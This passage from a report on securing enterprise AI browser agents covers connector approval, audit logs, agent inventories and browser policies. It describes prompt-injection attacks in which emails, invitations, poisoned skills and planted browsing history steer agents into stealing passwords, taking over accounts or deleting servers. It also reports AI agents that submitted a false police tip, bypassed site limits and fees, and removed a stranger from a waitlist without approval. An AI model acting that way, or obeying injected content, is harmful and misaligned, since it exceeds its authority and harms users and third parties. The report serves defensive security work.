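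But the screen also interrupted the agent. Suppose the agent reads an injected instruction to search the company's wiki, which the clerk has never used through Claude. Under individual consent, Claude would show a card asking the clerk to connect, which would look odd while processing an invoice. Under central approval, Claude connects silently and runs the search, unless a tool setting requires approval.

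This is more serious because one administrator's decision can cover every employee. If only 40 of Ramp's 2,000 employees needed a connector, approving it for everyone would give it to 1,960 people who didn't need it. Each person's existing permissions would still apply, so a designer with no ledger account would gain no access to the ledger. But nearly everyone can read much of a wiki or shared drive, and an injection that reached any of the 2,000 employees' agents could use that connection. Anthropic's settings allow an administrator to start with one team's role and add others later, which keeps the approval closer to the people who need it.

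An administrator can get back some of what the screen provided by monitoring new connections. Notion records each member's first managed connection in its audit log and can send the entry to the company's monitoring tools. The designer would not see the wiki connection appear, but someone on the security team could notice it if they had a reason to find it unusual among hundreds of legitimate ones.

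## Telling the agent's actions from the user's

An audit log can show that an employee's agent gained access to an application. It is harder to tell later whether the agent or the employee made a particular change, because several of the layers between the agent and the application remove information about who acted.

Suppose an auditor in February finds a stranger's bank account number in a €480 draft entry for the paper supplier from early December. The clerk does not remember the entry. The auditor wants to know whether the clerk or the invoice assistant entered the number, where it came from, and whether anyone approved it.

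### One entry by three routes

If the assistant filled in the ledger's web page in the clerk's signed-in browser, the ledger recorded the clerk as the author. The ledger may also have stored the laptop's network address and the browser version, but these would have been the same if the clerk had typed the entry.

If the assistant used a connector acting on the clerk's behalf, the ledger received a token. A 2021 IETF standard for a common type of access token requires the token to identify both the client application and the subject, normally the user. The ledger could then record "the clerk, through the invoice connector", although a ledger designed before agents existed might save only the clerk's name. If one Model Context Protocol (MCP) server uses the same client ID for several AI applications, the ledger can identify only the server, so the server has to record which application called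 it. Token passthrough, which MCP forbids, could also put the wrong source in the ledger's logs.

If a department's agents share a service account, the ledger records that account for every draft instead of the clerk's name. If a nightly import job uses the same account, the auditor also cannot tell whether an agent was involved. When agents share an account, the connector is the best place to record the clerk's name, provided that the AI application passes it the user's identity.

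| Log | What it could record | What it cannot establish alone |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Pages opened and extensions installed | Whether the clerk or the extension clicked |
| Identity provider | The clerk's sign-in and, for managed connections, which AI application received approval for the ledger | Anything the application did after connecting |
| Connector | The operation, its values, the time and the calling application | Where the values came from |
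| Ledger | The entry, the account that made it and perhaps the client application | Whether a model chose the values, or for whom a service account was acting |
| AI provider | The prompt, the text the model read and its tool calls | Whether the ledger kept the entry, or who really sent the prompt |

An auditor cannot establish from a single log that the stranger's account number in the ledger came from the supplier's email and that the clerk had not asked for it. The auditor has to match the AI provider's transcript with the ledger entry. If the number appears in an email and then in the agent's next tool call, that is strong evidence that it came from the email.

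The prompt itself needs some caution, because a transcript would presumably list a forged prompt, like those in ShadowPrompt and ClaudeBleed, as the clerk's.

### What Claude and ChatGPT export

Administrators can get some of these records from the AI vendors, but the coverage differs a lot between products, even from the same company.

| Product | Does the export include prompts and tool calls? | Default retention |
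|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome, on an Enterprise plan | Yes, if the company had already turned the export on | 6 years |
| Claude Cowork in the cloud, on an Enterprise plan | Yes | No set limit |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Yes | 30 days |
| ChatGPT Atlas, until August 2026 | No | No export to retain |

According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, the export for Claude's browser extension contains the user's prompts, Claude's responses, its tool calls and the text of the results. Anthropic assembles these from the requests that the extension sends to its servers, so the transcript can miss anything on the laptop that never reached Anthropic.

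The export replaces each image with a placeholder, and for a browser agent the missing screenshots are the most serious omission. If the assistant read the account number from the scanned invoice, the auditor would find the number in a later tool call but not the image it came from. A click at a point on the screen would also be hard to interpret without the screenshot. The export leaves out the model's reasoning as well.

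The export can also leave out part of a long page. By default, it cuts each text entry in a tool result to 10,000 bytes. A page snapshot can run to 50,000 characters, so the auditor might receive only the first fifth and miss an injected instruction near the bottom. Administrators can raise the limit to about a megabyte per entry, and should do so before concluding that a page contained nothing hostile.

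The export covers only people signed in with the company's Enterprise account, so the company can't retrieve sessions an employee runs from a personal Claude account on the same laptop. It also omits local sessions under a zero-data-retention agreement. Organisations that have turned on Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, get no transcripts from the browser extension and only 30 days of transcripts from Cowork and Claude Code on users' machines.

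Administrators retrieve the records through the Compliance API. Anthropic explains in its training material that it captures some of them, including transcripts from employees' machines, only while the API is on, so a company that turns it on after an incident cannot recover those records from earlier. Cowork and Claude Code sessions were missing from the API until August 2026, a gap Anthropic acknowledged in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*.

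An auditor will find it harder to tell whether a person approved an action in the extension than in Cowork. Cribl's *Stop guessing what your AI did* describes a separate stream of Cowork events that records whether a person approved an action or the software approved it automatically. Cribl sells software for handling such streams. Anthropic offers this monitoring for Cowork and Claude Code but does not list it for the extension's built-in chat. It sends no events until an administrator sets up a destination for them.

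OpenAI keeps its record for a much shorter time. Its *Compliance API documentation* describes an append-only log that keeps entries for 30 days, so the company has to download it continuously if it wants a longer history. By February, OpenAI would no longer hold the December transcript. The export includes tool calls, including those made through MCP, according to Cyberhaven (2026), a data-security company whose product reads the export.

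OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* warned customers that the Atlas browser produced no Compliance API logs and that company retention rules might not cover its agent's activity. OpenAI called the business version a beta and told customers not to use it with confidential or production data, so a company that followed the advice should have little to investigate. OpenAI's help page on the compliance log does not mention the Chrome extension that partly replaced Atlas. To find out whether the log covers the extension, a buyer could have it create a test entry and then look for its clicks in the log.

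Other providers' logs expire too. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) notes that Google Workspace keeps OAuth activity logs for six months by default on many plans. If the Vercel employee connected Context.ai's product when it came out in June 2025, the log entry for the OAuth grant could have expired before Vercel disclosed the breach in April 2026.

### The false police tip

A record of an agent's actions helps only if somebody reads it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. The cases fell into four groups: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, bypassing a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link shorteners to evade a tool's limits. Anthropic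 judged the real-world impact minimal.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in a Philadelphia police website's form about an unsolved murder, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page contained no description of a suspect. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

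Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to the police statement in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic told the police it had ended the automated test and added a validation step for future tests.

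Some record of the action survived the delay, since Anthropic could still quote the wording of the tip in October, but the company had not examined it in time. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* explains that Anthropic began reviewing transcripts in July, focusing on cybersecurity evaluations that were supposed to have no internet access, and only later widened the review to tests on live websites. If Anthropic had kept its transcripts for only 30 days, it would have deleted this one six weeks before anyone looked at it.

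Searching transcripts at this scale is also difficult. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a related search in which an AI agent helped examine about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth break-in to a real system. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This wider scan found no further incident as serious. An accounts department has far fewer transcripts, but probably has nobody assigned to read them.

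The police also had a record of the tip, which they found in their site's files after Anthropic contacted them. It had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, according to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip*. Claude had left the optional name and contact fields blank, and the message read like one from a witness. Keeping the form longer would not have shown the police that a model had written it; the request itself would have had to identify its sender.

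The episode is weak evidence about how well companies can trace their own agents, because it happened in an internal test with no employee giving instructions. But it shows that an agent's operator and a website's owner can both have a record of the same action for over two months without either recognising the problem.

### Keeping the agent's name on the record

The simplest improvement is to give each agent its own identity. If the invoice assistant had its own account in the ledger, the auditor could at least separate its entries from those of employees, scheduled jobs and other agents.

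There is no common standard for agent identities, and vendors have built their own. Microsoft previewed agent identities in its Entra directory in 2025. Either a user or an agent owns each Claude cloud session. An agent-owned session also carries the ID of the person who started it, but Anthropic notes that this ID can be missing for sessions that begin in Slack. These IDs stay in Anthropic's records. The ledger receives only the credential that the connector presents, so it still needs a way to determine who the agent was working for.

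*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard since 2020, distinguishes impersonation, in which the service cannot tell the agent from the user, from delegation, in which the token identifies both. If an invoice assistant acted for a clerk under delegation, the token's "sub" field would identify the clerk and its "act" field would identify the assistant. If the assistant handed the work to a second agent, the token could nest one "act" field inside another to record the chain. Of the agents in that chain, the service should consider only the current one when it decides whether to allow a request.

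The standard is mature, but "act" is optional and MCP does not require it. Enterprise-managed connections come close to providing the same information, since the identity provider's assertion names both the clerk and the AI application. The ledger's authorization server therefore receives both names, but the ledger's developer has to make sure they reach the history that an auditor reads. The token would still look the same whether the clerk dictated the account number or Claude took it from an email.

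To find out which, the auditor has to connect the ledger entry to the right transcript. Matching by time is unreliable on a busy morning, especially because Claude's export gives every message from the same model call the same timestamp. A shared task identifier would be better. Trace Context, a W3C standard since 2020, defines a random identifier that each service passes to the next with a request. Monitoring tools widely support it, mostly for diagnosing slow or failed requests. Many of these tools store only a sample of requests, so the one entry an auditor needs from December may be missing. The identifier is also unsigned, so anyone who sends a request can make up an identifier.

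A connector's developer can get much of the benefit before the ledger supports the standard. The connector could write a task number into the draft's reference field and return the ledger's entry number to the agent. Claude's export includes the text of tool results, so the auditor could then search the transcripts for the entry number.

None of this helps when the agent works in the browser and the website has no connector. In that case, the agent's operator can sign its web requests. *HTTP Message Signatures*, an IETF standard since 2024, lets a sender sign chosen parts of a request with a private key. The operator publishes the matching public key, which the website uses to check the signature. In 2025 the IETF set up the Web Bot Auth working group to agree on how automated clients should use these signatures. OpenAI's cloud-based ChatGPT agent began signing its requests that year, and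 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began verifying such signatures. Adoption depends on both the agent's vendor and the website.

Signing requests suits an agent whose browser runs on the vendor's servers, because every request from that browser comes from the agent. An extension shares a browser with the user, so it would have to sign only the requests that its own clicks cause. It would also need either a signing key on the user's laptop or a server to sign each request. A key on the laptop would be worth stealing, since a thief could use it to make other software look like the agent.

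A signature would have been most useful in the Philadelphia case. If Claude's test had signed its requests and the police site had checked the signatures, the police could have seen in July that the tip came from Anthropic's software. For the ledger entry, a signature might show that an agent made the request, but it would not normally identify the clerk or the email behind it.

### What fuller logs collect

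Transcripts can reveal much more about employees' private lives than agent names and task numbers do. When the assistant searches the clerk's mailbox for an invoice, a message from the clerk's doctor may be on the same page, and its text can enter the transcript and stay there for six years. Anthropic does not mask credentials, web addresses or personal data in the export. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Claude could read characters in a masked password field, so the record could contain a working password.

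Turning off content capture removes only some of this. Cowork's event stream still includes email addresses, folder paths and error messages, and Anthropic cautions that an error message can repeat part of the request that caused it. Claude Code also keeps copies outside the official export, as plain-text transcripts stored on the user's machine for 30 days by default.

Employees may not realise how much their employer can read. ChatGPT lets them lock a chat with a PIN, but authorised administrators can still retrieve its messages through the compliance log. OpenAI sensibly allows only a workspace owner to grant access to messages, since one credential can expose so much. A Claude compliance key that can read session transcripts may cover every linked organisation in the company. Whoever stole it could read the mail, payroll figures and passwords from hundreds of agents' sessions, more than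 any one of those agents could reach.

The company could set a short retention period at Anthropic and keep its own copy of the prompts, tool calls and entry numbers, without the text of the pages and emails. This would remove most of the private material and still show that the assistant had entered the account number. It would also remove the supplier's email, so by February the auditor could no longer show where the number had come from.

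## Taking inventory and working out combined authority

A company can only collect logs from software it knows about. When the security non-profit OWASP released its list of the main risks of AI agents in December 2025, Keren Katz, who co-leads work on the list, said companies were already exposed to attacks on agents, "often without realizing that agents are running in their environments". Katz works for Tenable, which sells security software, but the Vercel incident supports the point, since one employee's grant of access to an outside product made it possible.

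Borah recommends that companies first find out which employees run agents and what those agents have authority over. Companies can answer the first question mostly by collecting reports. The second is harder, because an agent's authority depends on how its extensions, frames and connectors combine.

### What to record for each layer

Official guidance outlines what to inventory. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies in the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends a registry of agents, another of third-party components, and a list of approved tools and versions. The draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, suggests a "bill of materials" for AI software, which is a list of its components. According to the National Law Review, the draft also calls for inventories of agents, APIs, keys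 and the permissions of embedded AI features.

More detailed US guidance is still some way off. NIST plans security controls for single agents and for groups of agents, but *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated in October 2026, offers an outline for predictive AI only. ("Super Intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.) NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) is still collecting comments on a possible project about agent identity, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. For now, companies have to decide for themselves what to record about extensions, frames and connectors.

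Eight fields should cover most of what an investigator or administrator needs. The table gives their values for Claude's browser extension, the frame that displays scanned invoices in the supplier portal, and a ledger connector with full access.

| Field | Extension: Claude in Chrome | Frame: scanned invoice | Connector: ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner in the company | Head of accounts | Purchasing manager, who deals with the supplier | Finance systems manager |
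| Publisher | Anthropic, through the Chrome Web Store | The document-hosting firm, which the supplier chose | The connector's developer |
| Version and update route | The version on each laptop; Chrome installs updates from the store | No visible version; the host or the supplier can change it at any time | The developer updates it on its own server; record the operations offered on the approval date |
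| Who can send it instructions | The employee, claude.ai (fixed tasks), Claude Code, and anyone whose text the agent reads | The portal's scripts, by message; the supplier chooses the scan | Any approved AI application with a valid token |
| What it reads and changes | Every signed-in site, unless an administrator limits it to approved domains | Displays the scan and receives anything typed into the frame | Reads, creates, changes and deletes ledger records |
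| Identity, credential and lifetime | The employee; each site's cookie, until that session ends | Perhaps the employee's account with the host; a cookie or a private link, for as long as the host allows | The employee; an access token lasting about an hour, which the AI application can renew |
| Logs | Transcripts in Anthropic's export, without screenshots | The host's own request log; company network records may show the host's name | The connector's call log and the ledger's history |
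| How to switch it off | Claude's organisation settings, or a Chrome policy that blocks the extension | Block the host's address in the browser | Disable it in the AI application and revoke the grant at the ledger |

The version matters because software changes after a company approves it. According to Techlicious, Claude's extension went through eight versions between Manifold Security's report in May 2026 and 7 July, and none of them fixed the flaw. An entry that lists only "Claude in Chrome, approved" would not help anyone tell whether a particular laptop had a particular fix.

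Attackers can also exploit updates. Zenity found a campaign that copied legitimate agent "skills", which are packaged instructions that an agent loads for a type of task. The copies were harmless long enough to build a clean record, so a review on the day of installation would have found nothing wrong. Their publishers then added instructions to collect passwords and keys. That family of skills had more than a million installations in total.

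The hardest field to fill in is probably who can send instructions. Before January 2026, a complete entry for Claude's extension would have included an old CAPTCHA component on an Anthropic subdomain, which Anthropic seems to have overlooked. Browsing history is another unexpected source of instructions. Zenity planted false entries in it, which agents later read as facts about the user. In one test, this led Gemini to delete live servers in the victim's Amazon cloud account.

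### Where the entries come from

No single list covers all three layers, so an administrator has to combine several.

| Source | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Managed-browser report | Extensions on the company's browsers, with their versions and permissions | Browsers the company does not manage, and agents built into the browser |
| Lists of OAuth grants and approved applications | Applications that staff have connected to their work accounts, with scopes | Personal accounts, keys pasted into configuration files, and grants made at other services |
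| Connector settings in the AI application | Connectors and tools that the company has turned on | Connectors in other AI products, and some servers on employees' own machines |
| Network records | The names of hosts that company machines contact, including hosts of embedded frames | Most encrypted content, machines on other networks, and calls between two cloud services |

Google's management console for Chrome can produce the first of these. It would list Claude's extension but not the Gemini assistant, because Gemini is part of Chrome. An administrator has to look for built-in assistants, including Copilot in Edge, in the browser's AI settings and policies instead.

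Google Workspace and Microsoft Entra can list the outside applications that have access to the company's accounts. The "Allow All" grant at Vercel should have appeared in that kind of list. But if the clerk connected the invoice assistant to the ledger through the ledger's own sign-in page, the identity provider may have no record of the connection, and the company will have to look for it in the ledger.

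Personal accounts are hard to find in any of these sources. If an employee signs in to Claude's extension with a personal account on a work laptop, the browser report will show the extension, but the company's Claude settings won't show the account or its connectors. An employee's home browser doesn't appear at all, even though, as with Dispatch, an extension there might be able to send commands to a work laptop.

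Network records are the main automatic way to find frames, since the browser has to contact each frame's host. They do not show which page contained the frame, or whether a person or an agent opened it. They also miss many connector calls, which go from the AI vendor's servers to the ledger's without passing through the company's network.

Someone could also open the pages the job uses and list the origin of every frame. This list covers only one visit, and an advertising slot may contain a different company's frame a minute later. Some sites send browsers a "frame-src" rule that limits which origins their pages may embed. If the supplier portal does this, its rule is a better basis for the inventory because it also covers frames that didn't appear during the visit.

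The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key that is not in the registry. Comparing two lists can also reveal gaps that neither shows alone. Suppose the browser report shows Claude's extension on 40 laptops, but the company's transcripts come from only 31 of them. The employees with the other nine laptops may never have used the extension, or some may be using it with personal accounts.

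### What can cause what to act

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, and through the agent can change contracts and approve payments. Someone who had reviewed only the tool would have found little risk.

According to the guidance, analysing components one at a time is therefore not enough. It recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method for finding harm that arises from interactions between parts of a system, even when each part works correctly. The full method takes considerable effort, but a company can get some of the benefit by drawing a graph with a box for each person or program and an arrow from A to B wherever A can cause B to act.

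For the invoice assistant, the arrows would include these:

- The employee to the agent, through the side panel
- The supplier to the agent, through emails and scanned invoices
- The document host to the agent, through the frame in the portal
- The layout tool on claude.ai to the agent, if the agent's software accepts prompts from that site
- The agent to the browser extension
- The agent to the mail connector and to the ledger connector

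The arrows show the direction of influence, which may be opposite to that of a network request. The agent fetches the supplier's email, but the arrow runs from the supplier to the agent because the email's text might change what the agent does. A map of data flows, which NIST's draft also calls for, would not necessarily show this influence.

Each program can carry out certain operations directly, and each operation belongs to an application. "Delete, ledger" is one such pair. To find the effective authority of any box, start there, follow every arrow as far as it leads, and collect the pairs belonging to every box on the way. In symbols:

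A(x) = ⋃ D(y), for every y in R(x)

Here A(x) is the effective authority of x, R(x) contains x and everything reachable from it by following arrows, and D(y) is the set of pairs that y can carry out directly. The ⋃ sign means a union, so a pair that several programs can carry out counts once.

The supplier's arrow leads to the agent, and the agent's arrows lead to everything else. The supplier therefore has the same effective authority as the agent, though it has no account in any of the company's applications. The document host and the layout tool also have this authority. These results are cautious upper limits of the kind Miller and Shapiro describe, since an arrow shows that an injection could work but doesn't measure how often it would.

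The upper limit can be too high when one program can make another do only a few things. For example, Anthropic's extension accepts only nine fixed tasks from claude.ai. A more accurate graph would put those tasks in a separate box and draw the arrow from claude.ai to that box instead of to the agent. But one of the tasks has Claude go through a Gmail inbox, where it may read an attacker's email. A cautious reviewer would therefore also draw an arrow from the tasks to the agent, which would give the layout tool back most of the authority that the extra box had removed.

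### The invoice assistant's 48 pairs

The employee's browser is signed in to twelve applications. Suppose each offers four operations (read, create, change and delete) and the employee may use all of them. This gives the extension 12 × 4 = 48 pairs of application and operation. Suppose the company has also given the agent connectors with full access to mail and the ledger.

| Route | Pairs it can carry out | Pairs it adds to the total |
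|---|---|---|
| Browser extension, twelve applications | 48 | 48 |
| Mail connector | 4 | 0 |
| Ledger connector | 4 | 0 |
| All three together | | 48 |

The three routes would add up to 56, but the browser already reaches all eight of the connectors' pairs, so the union is 48.

The task needs four pairs: read mail, read the portal, read the ledger and create a ledger entry. The other 44, or about 92% of the agent's effective authority, are excess. Of these, 36 belong to the nine applications unrelated to invoices. The remaining eight are in the three applications the task uses: creating, changing and deleting in mail and in the portal, and changing and deleting in the ledger. "Create" in mail includes sending a message, so even an agent limited to these three applications might still send an invoice to a stranger.

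A real calculation would start from the employee's actual rights. If the clerk can only view payslips, payroll contributes one pair instead of four and the total falls to 45. The connectors add nothing to the total only because they work within the clerk's own rights. If the clerk could not delete ledger entries but the ledger connector used a service account that could, the connector would add one pair that the browser lacks. A reviewer who checked only the clerk's rights would miss it.

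Two connectors that add no pairs may still add risk because they can reach their eight pairs after the employee has closed the browser.

### One request that reached five services

PleaseFix is Zenity's name for a group of attacks in which ordinary content redirects a browser agent during a routine task. Zenity (2026) disclosed the first of them, against Perplexity's Comet browser, on 3 March. It presented a wider set at the Black Hat conference in August, covering Comet, Atlas, Edge, Gemini in Chrome and Claude's extension. The attacks that used Atlas to send WhatsApp messages and place an Amazon order belong to this group.

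In the Claude demonstration, the user asked for a summary of recent emails. That request needs one pair, reading mail. One of the emails contained an injection. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* reports that, as a result, the attacker copied the victim's Gmail, gained access to every file in their Google Drive, and took over their Slack, X and Claude accounts.

The graph would predict the Gmail and Drive takeovers, because the browser was signed in to both. The Slack and X takeovers are more surprising because, as Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* explains, they used codes that the services sent to the victim's mailbox, so the browser did not have to be signed in to either service. A graph should therefore have arrows from the mailbox to every account whose sign-in codes or password resets arrive there. If the invoice clerk has one such account outside the twelve, perhaps for booking travel,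 and a code from the mailbox is enough to open it, the total rises from 48 pairs to 52.

By taking over the Claude account, the attacker also gained access to any connectors the victim had attached to it. For the invoice assistant, this would create a loop in the graph from the agent to the mailbox, then to the clerk's Claude account, and then to the mail and ledger connectors. The connectors gave the agent no additional authority, but an attacker who controlled the account could try to use them from any computer.

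Zenity's overview describes its attacks as needing no human intervention and notes that this one worked even when Claude was set to ask before acting. According to the more detailed account, however, the attack on Drive in that mode still required the victim to approve a plan that listed Drive as well as mail. The plan looked reasonable, so many people might approve it, but they would have had a chance to refuse.

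Zenity reported the problem to Anthropic on 27 December 2025. Anthropic closed the report a month later as "informative" and told Zenity that a second report, on the account takeovers, was ineligible for its disclosure programme. The Claude results therefore rest mainly on a demonstration by Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. The same email would probably succeed less often now. In August, Anthropic published tests that used attacks from professional testers. Without extra safeguards, 17.6% of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 3.8% for Opus 5.

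The Comet attack on the password manager 1Password is better supported, since both vendors acknowledged it. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes a test setup in which 1Password's browser extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and could sign the browser in to the user's vault automatically. A malicious calendar invitation led Comet to open the vault and send a stored password to the researchers' server. Each product was working as intended, but together they let whoever wrote the invitation read the user's passwords.

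An inventory that listed the two extensions separately would omit this connection. In the graph, an arrow runs from the agent to the password manager, and more arrows run from there to every account in the vault. If the invoice clerk's vault held working logins for 30 more applications, the upper limit would be 42 × 4 = 168 pairs. A second sign-in factor outside the vault would remove some of those arrows. 1Password has since added settings that disable automatic sign-in and require confirmation before it fills in a password, but users have to turn them on.

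Zenity also found that agents could reach programs on the user's computer that accept requests from a browser. The researchers used Comet to take control of the machine through a local AI tool, and Edge's agent corrupted a database through its administration page. The clerk may have no such programs, but a software developer often has several. These programs wouldn't appear in a list of signed-in websites, so a developer's inventory has to include them separately.

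### What the count leaves out

Each pair counts as one, however much data it covers. Reading the clerk's mailbox is one pair whether the mailbox holds 60 messages or 40,000, so the count wouldn't change if the company gave the assistant a separate invoice mailbox instead.

Each of the four operations also covers actions that differ greatly in severity. Correcting a supplier's telephone number and replacing its bank account number are both "change, portal". In the ledger, "create" covers both a draft that a manager will check and one below €500 that the nightly job will post without review. Splitting these into separate operations would make the graph more accurate, but would take longer for twelve applications.

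The count also doesn't show the dangerous combinations that Trail of Bits warned about. An agent that can both read payroll and send mail can email payslips to a stranger, but those two abilities account for only two of the 48 pairs.

The count also doesn't show whether anyone could undo an action. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had bypassed an Australian gym's booking rules to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval and could not reverse the change. That removal would be one pair in a graph, even though it harmed someone who was not using the agent.

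Someone in accounts could go through the 44 excess pairs and mark those that could move money, send data outside the company or make an irreversible change. Changing bank details in the portal would need a mark even if the agent never had a reason to do it. This may be more useful than scoring each pair for severity, since the scores would be largely guesswork.

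## Setting limits in a deployment

The invoice assistant's job needs four pairs of application and operation, but its three routes can carry out 48. To remove a pair, a company has to block it on every route that can carry it out, so limiting one route to an application may not reduce the total.

### From 48 pairs to four

An administrator would probably start with the connectors, because their settings list the available operations. Limiting the mail connector to reading, and the ledger connector to reading and creating entries, removes five of their eight pairs. The total stays at 48, because the clerk's browser is still signed in to both applications and the agent can delete a message or a ledger entry there.

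| Change | Browser | Mail connector | Ledger connector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 4 | 4 | 48 |
| Narrow only the connectors | 48 | 1 | 2 | 48 |
| Restrict only the browser, to the portal | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Do both | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Do both, with a read-only portal account | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If the administrator restricts the browser to the supplier portal but leaves the connectors unchanged, the three routes no longer overlap, so their pairs total 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. If the administrator also narrows the connectors, the total is 4 + 1 + 2 = 7. Narrowing the connectors lowers the total by 5 here, although it had no effect without the browser restriction.

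The agent still doesn't need three of those seven pairs, which let it create, change and delete records in the portal. A list of permitted sites can't remove them, because the agent has to open the portal to read the order. If the supplier provides a read-only account, the browser's share falls to one pair and the total to four. The portal enforces this limit on every request, so it holds even if an injection succeeds or the agent's extension has a bug.

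In the notation for the graph of influence, a pair leaves A(x) only if no y in R(x) has that pair in D(y).

The result depends on what the company wants the assistant to do. If it also has to mark invoices as received, its account needs permission to change portal records, which adds a fifth pair. Unless the portal has a separate role for marking invoices, that permission also allows the account to change bank details.

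Four pairs still let the agent do damage. "Read, mail" lets it read sign-in codes if other services send them to the same mailbox. A separate mailbox for invoices would prevent this. "Create, ledger" lets it create drafts below €500, which the nightly job posts without review. The ledger's owner could exclude the agent's drafts from that job.

### A separate profile and account

The company can't restrict the clerk's everyday browser to the portal, because the clerk needs the other applications. It can instead create a second browser profile for the agent. Each profile has its own cookies, saved passwords and extensions, so the agent's profile starts signed out of all twelve applications.

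Giving the agent a new browser profile helps much less if the clerk signs in to it with their usual work account. Many companies use single sign-on, in which one sign-in at the identity provider gives access to every application. The agent could then visit payroll, and the identity provider would sign it in without a password. The agent therefore needs its own account, with access only to the applications it uses.

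Saved passwords can also undo the separation. According to Google's *Gemini in Chrome*, the browser's agent can sign in to sites with Google Password Manager if the user permits it. The agent's profile should therefore contain no password except the one for the portal.

Microsoft has started building this kind of separation into Edge. Mynavi News' *Microsoft EdgeにAIエージェントの新機能、複数サイトにまたがる作業を自動化* (2026) describes a preview, announced in November 2026, in which each agent works in its own window with its own Entra identity. This should make the agent's actions easier to distinguish from the clerk's. But the agent still works within the user's existing rights, so the separate window alone doesn't reduce the 48 pairs.

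A company can also move the agent off the clerk's computer. @IT's *MicrosoftがAIエージェント管理で新製品 「野良AI」使用者の特定、ブロックに対応* (2026) describes Windows 365 for Agents, a managed cloud PC for running agents that Microsoft released in May as a US-only preview. An agent there would have no direct access to programs on the clerk's laptop. Zenity used that kind of program to take over a machine through Comet.

### Browser policies and their gaps

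Administrators control managed browsers through policies, which are named settings that employees can't change.

| Purpose | Chrome policy | Edge policy |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the browser's own agent on or off | GeminiActOnWebSettings | AllowBrowsingWithCopilot |
| List sites where that agent may act | GeminiActOnWebAllowedForURLs | BrowsingWithCopilotAllowList |
| List sites where it may not | GeminiActOnWebBlockedForURLs | BrowsingWithCopilotBlockList |
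| Stop anyone opening a site | URLBlocklist | URLBlocklist |
| Block all extensions except approved ones | ExtensionInstallBlocklist and ExtensionInstallAllowlist | The same two names |

Policies with "Gemini" or "Copilot" in their names cover only the browser's built-in agent. Blocking the payroll site for Gemini would not stop Claude's extension from opening it. An administrator can limit Claude to approved domains in Claude's own settings, but then the company depends on Anthropic's software to enforce the limit.

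Google's *Allow or block access to websites* describes URLBlocklist, which doesn't depend on the agent's vendor because the browser itself refuses to open a blocked page for anyone. In the agent's profile, the administrator could block every site except the portal and the site of the firm that hosts the portal's scans. The same rule would make the clerk's everyday profile useless, which is another reason to give the agent a separate profile.

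Where the administrator sets a policy also determines when it applies. Google's *Set Chrome policies for users or browsers* explains that policies for users apply when someone signs in with a managed account, but not a personal Gmail account. Policies for an enrolled browser apply on its computer even if nobody signs in. The portal-only rule therefore belongs on the agent's account, while a rule against unapproved extensions belongs on the browser.

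Edge's site lists can't treat two pages of the same site differently. Microsoft's *Browsing with Copilot Blocked URLs* says Edge matches only the origin and ignores any path in the rule. An administrator who tried to block only the portal's bank-details page would block the whole portal for Copilot. The read-only account is therefore necessary even with a carefully written site list.

Microsoft also says on its page that the most specific rule applies and that the block list takes precedence, which can conflict. The block list presumably takes precedence only when two rules are equally specific, but an administrator who blocks a supplier's domain and allows its portal subdomain should test the result. The policy requires Edge 148 or later on Windows or macOS and doesn't apply to a profile signed in with a personal Microsoft account.

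Edge's agent isn't available until the administrator adds at least one site to the allow list. The quickest way to do that is to switch on a ready-made list of common work sites, which Microsoft's *Configure browsing with Copilot* describes. This would be a mistake for the invoice assistant, which needs only one site.

Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether companies can use Chrome's agent. Its help page says "auto browse", the feature that lets Gemini act on websites, is not available to managed users. But *New ways to navigate the AI era with Google’s enterprise platforms* (Still and Berschadski, 2026) announced in April that administrators could turn it on for eligible Workspace users in the US. An administrator who relied on the help page might assume nobody had the feature and leave the policies unset.

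### Limiting the other extensions

The agent's browser profile should normally contain only the agent's own extension. This prevents attacks like ClaudeBleed in that profile, because the layout tool that sent prompts on claude.ai would not be installed.

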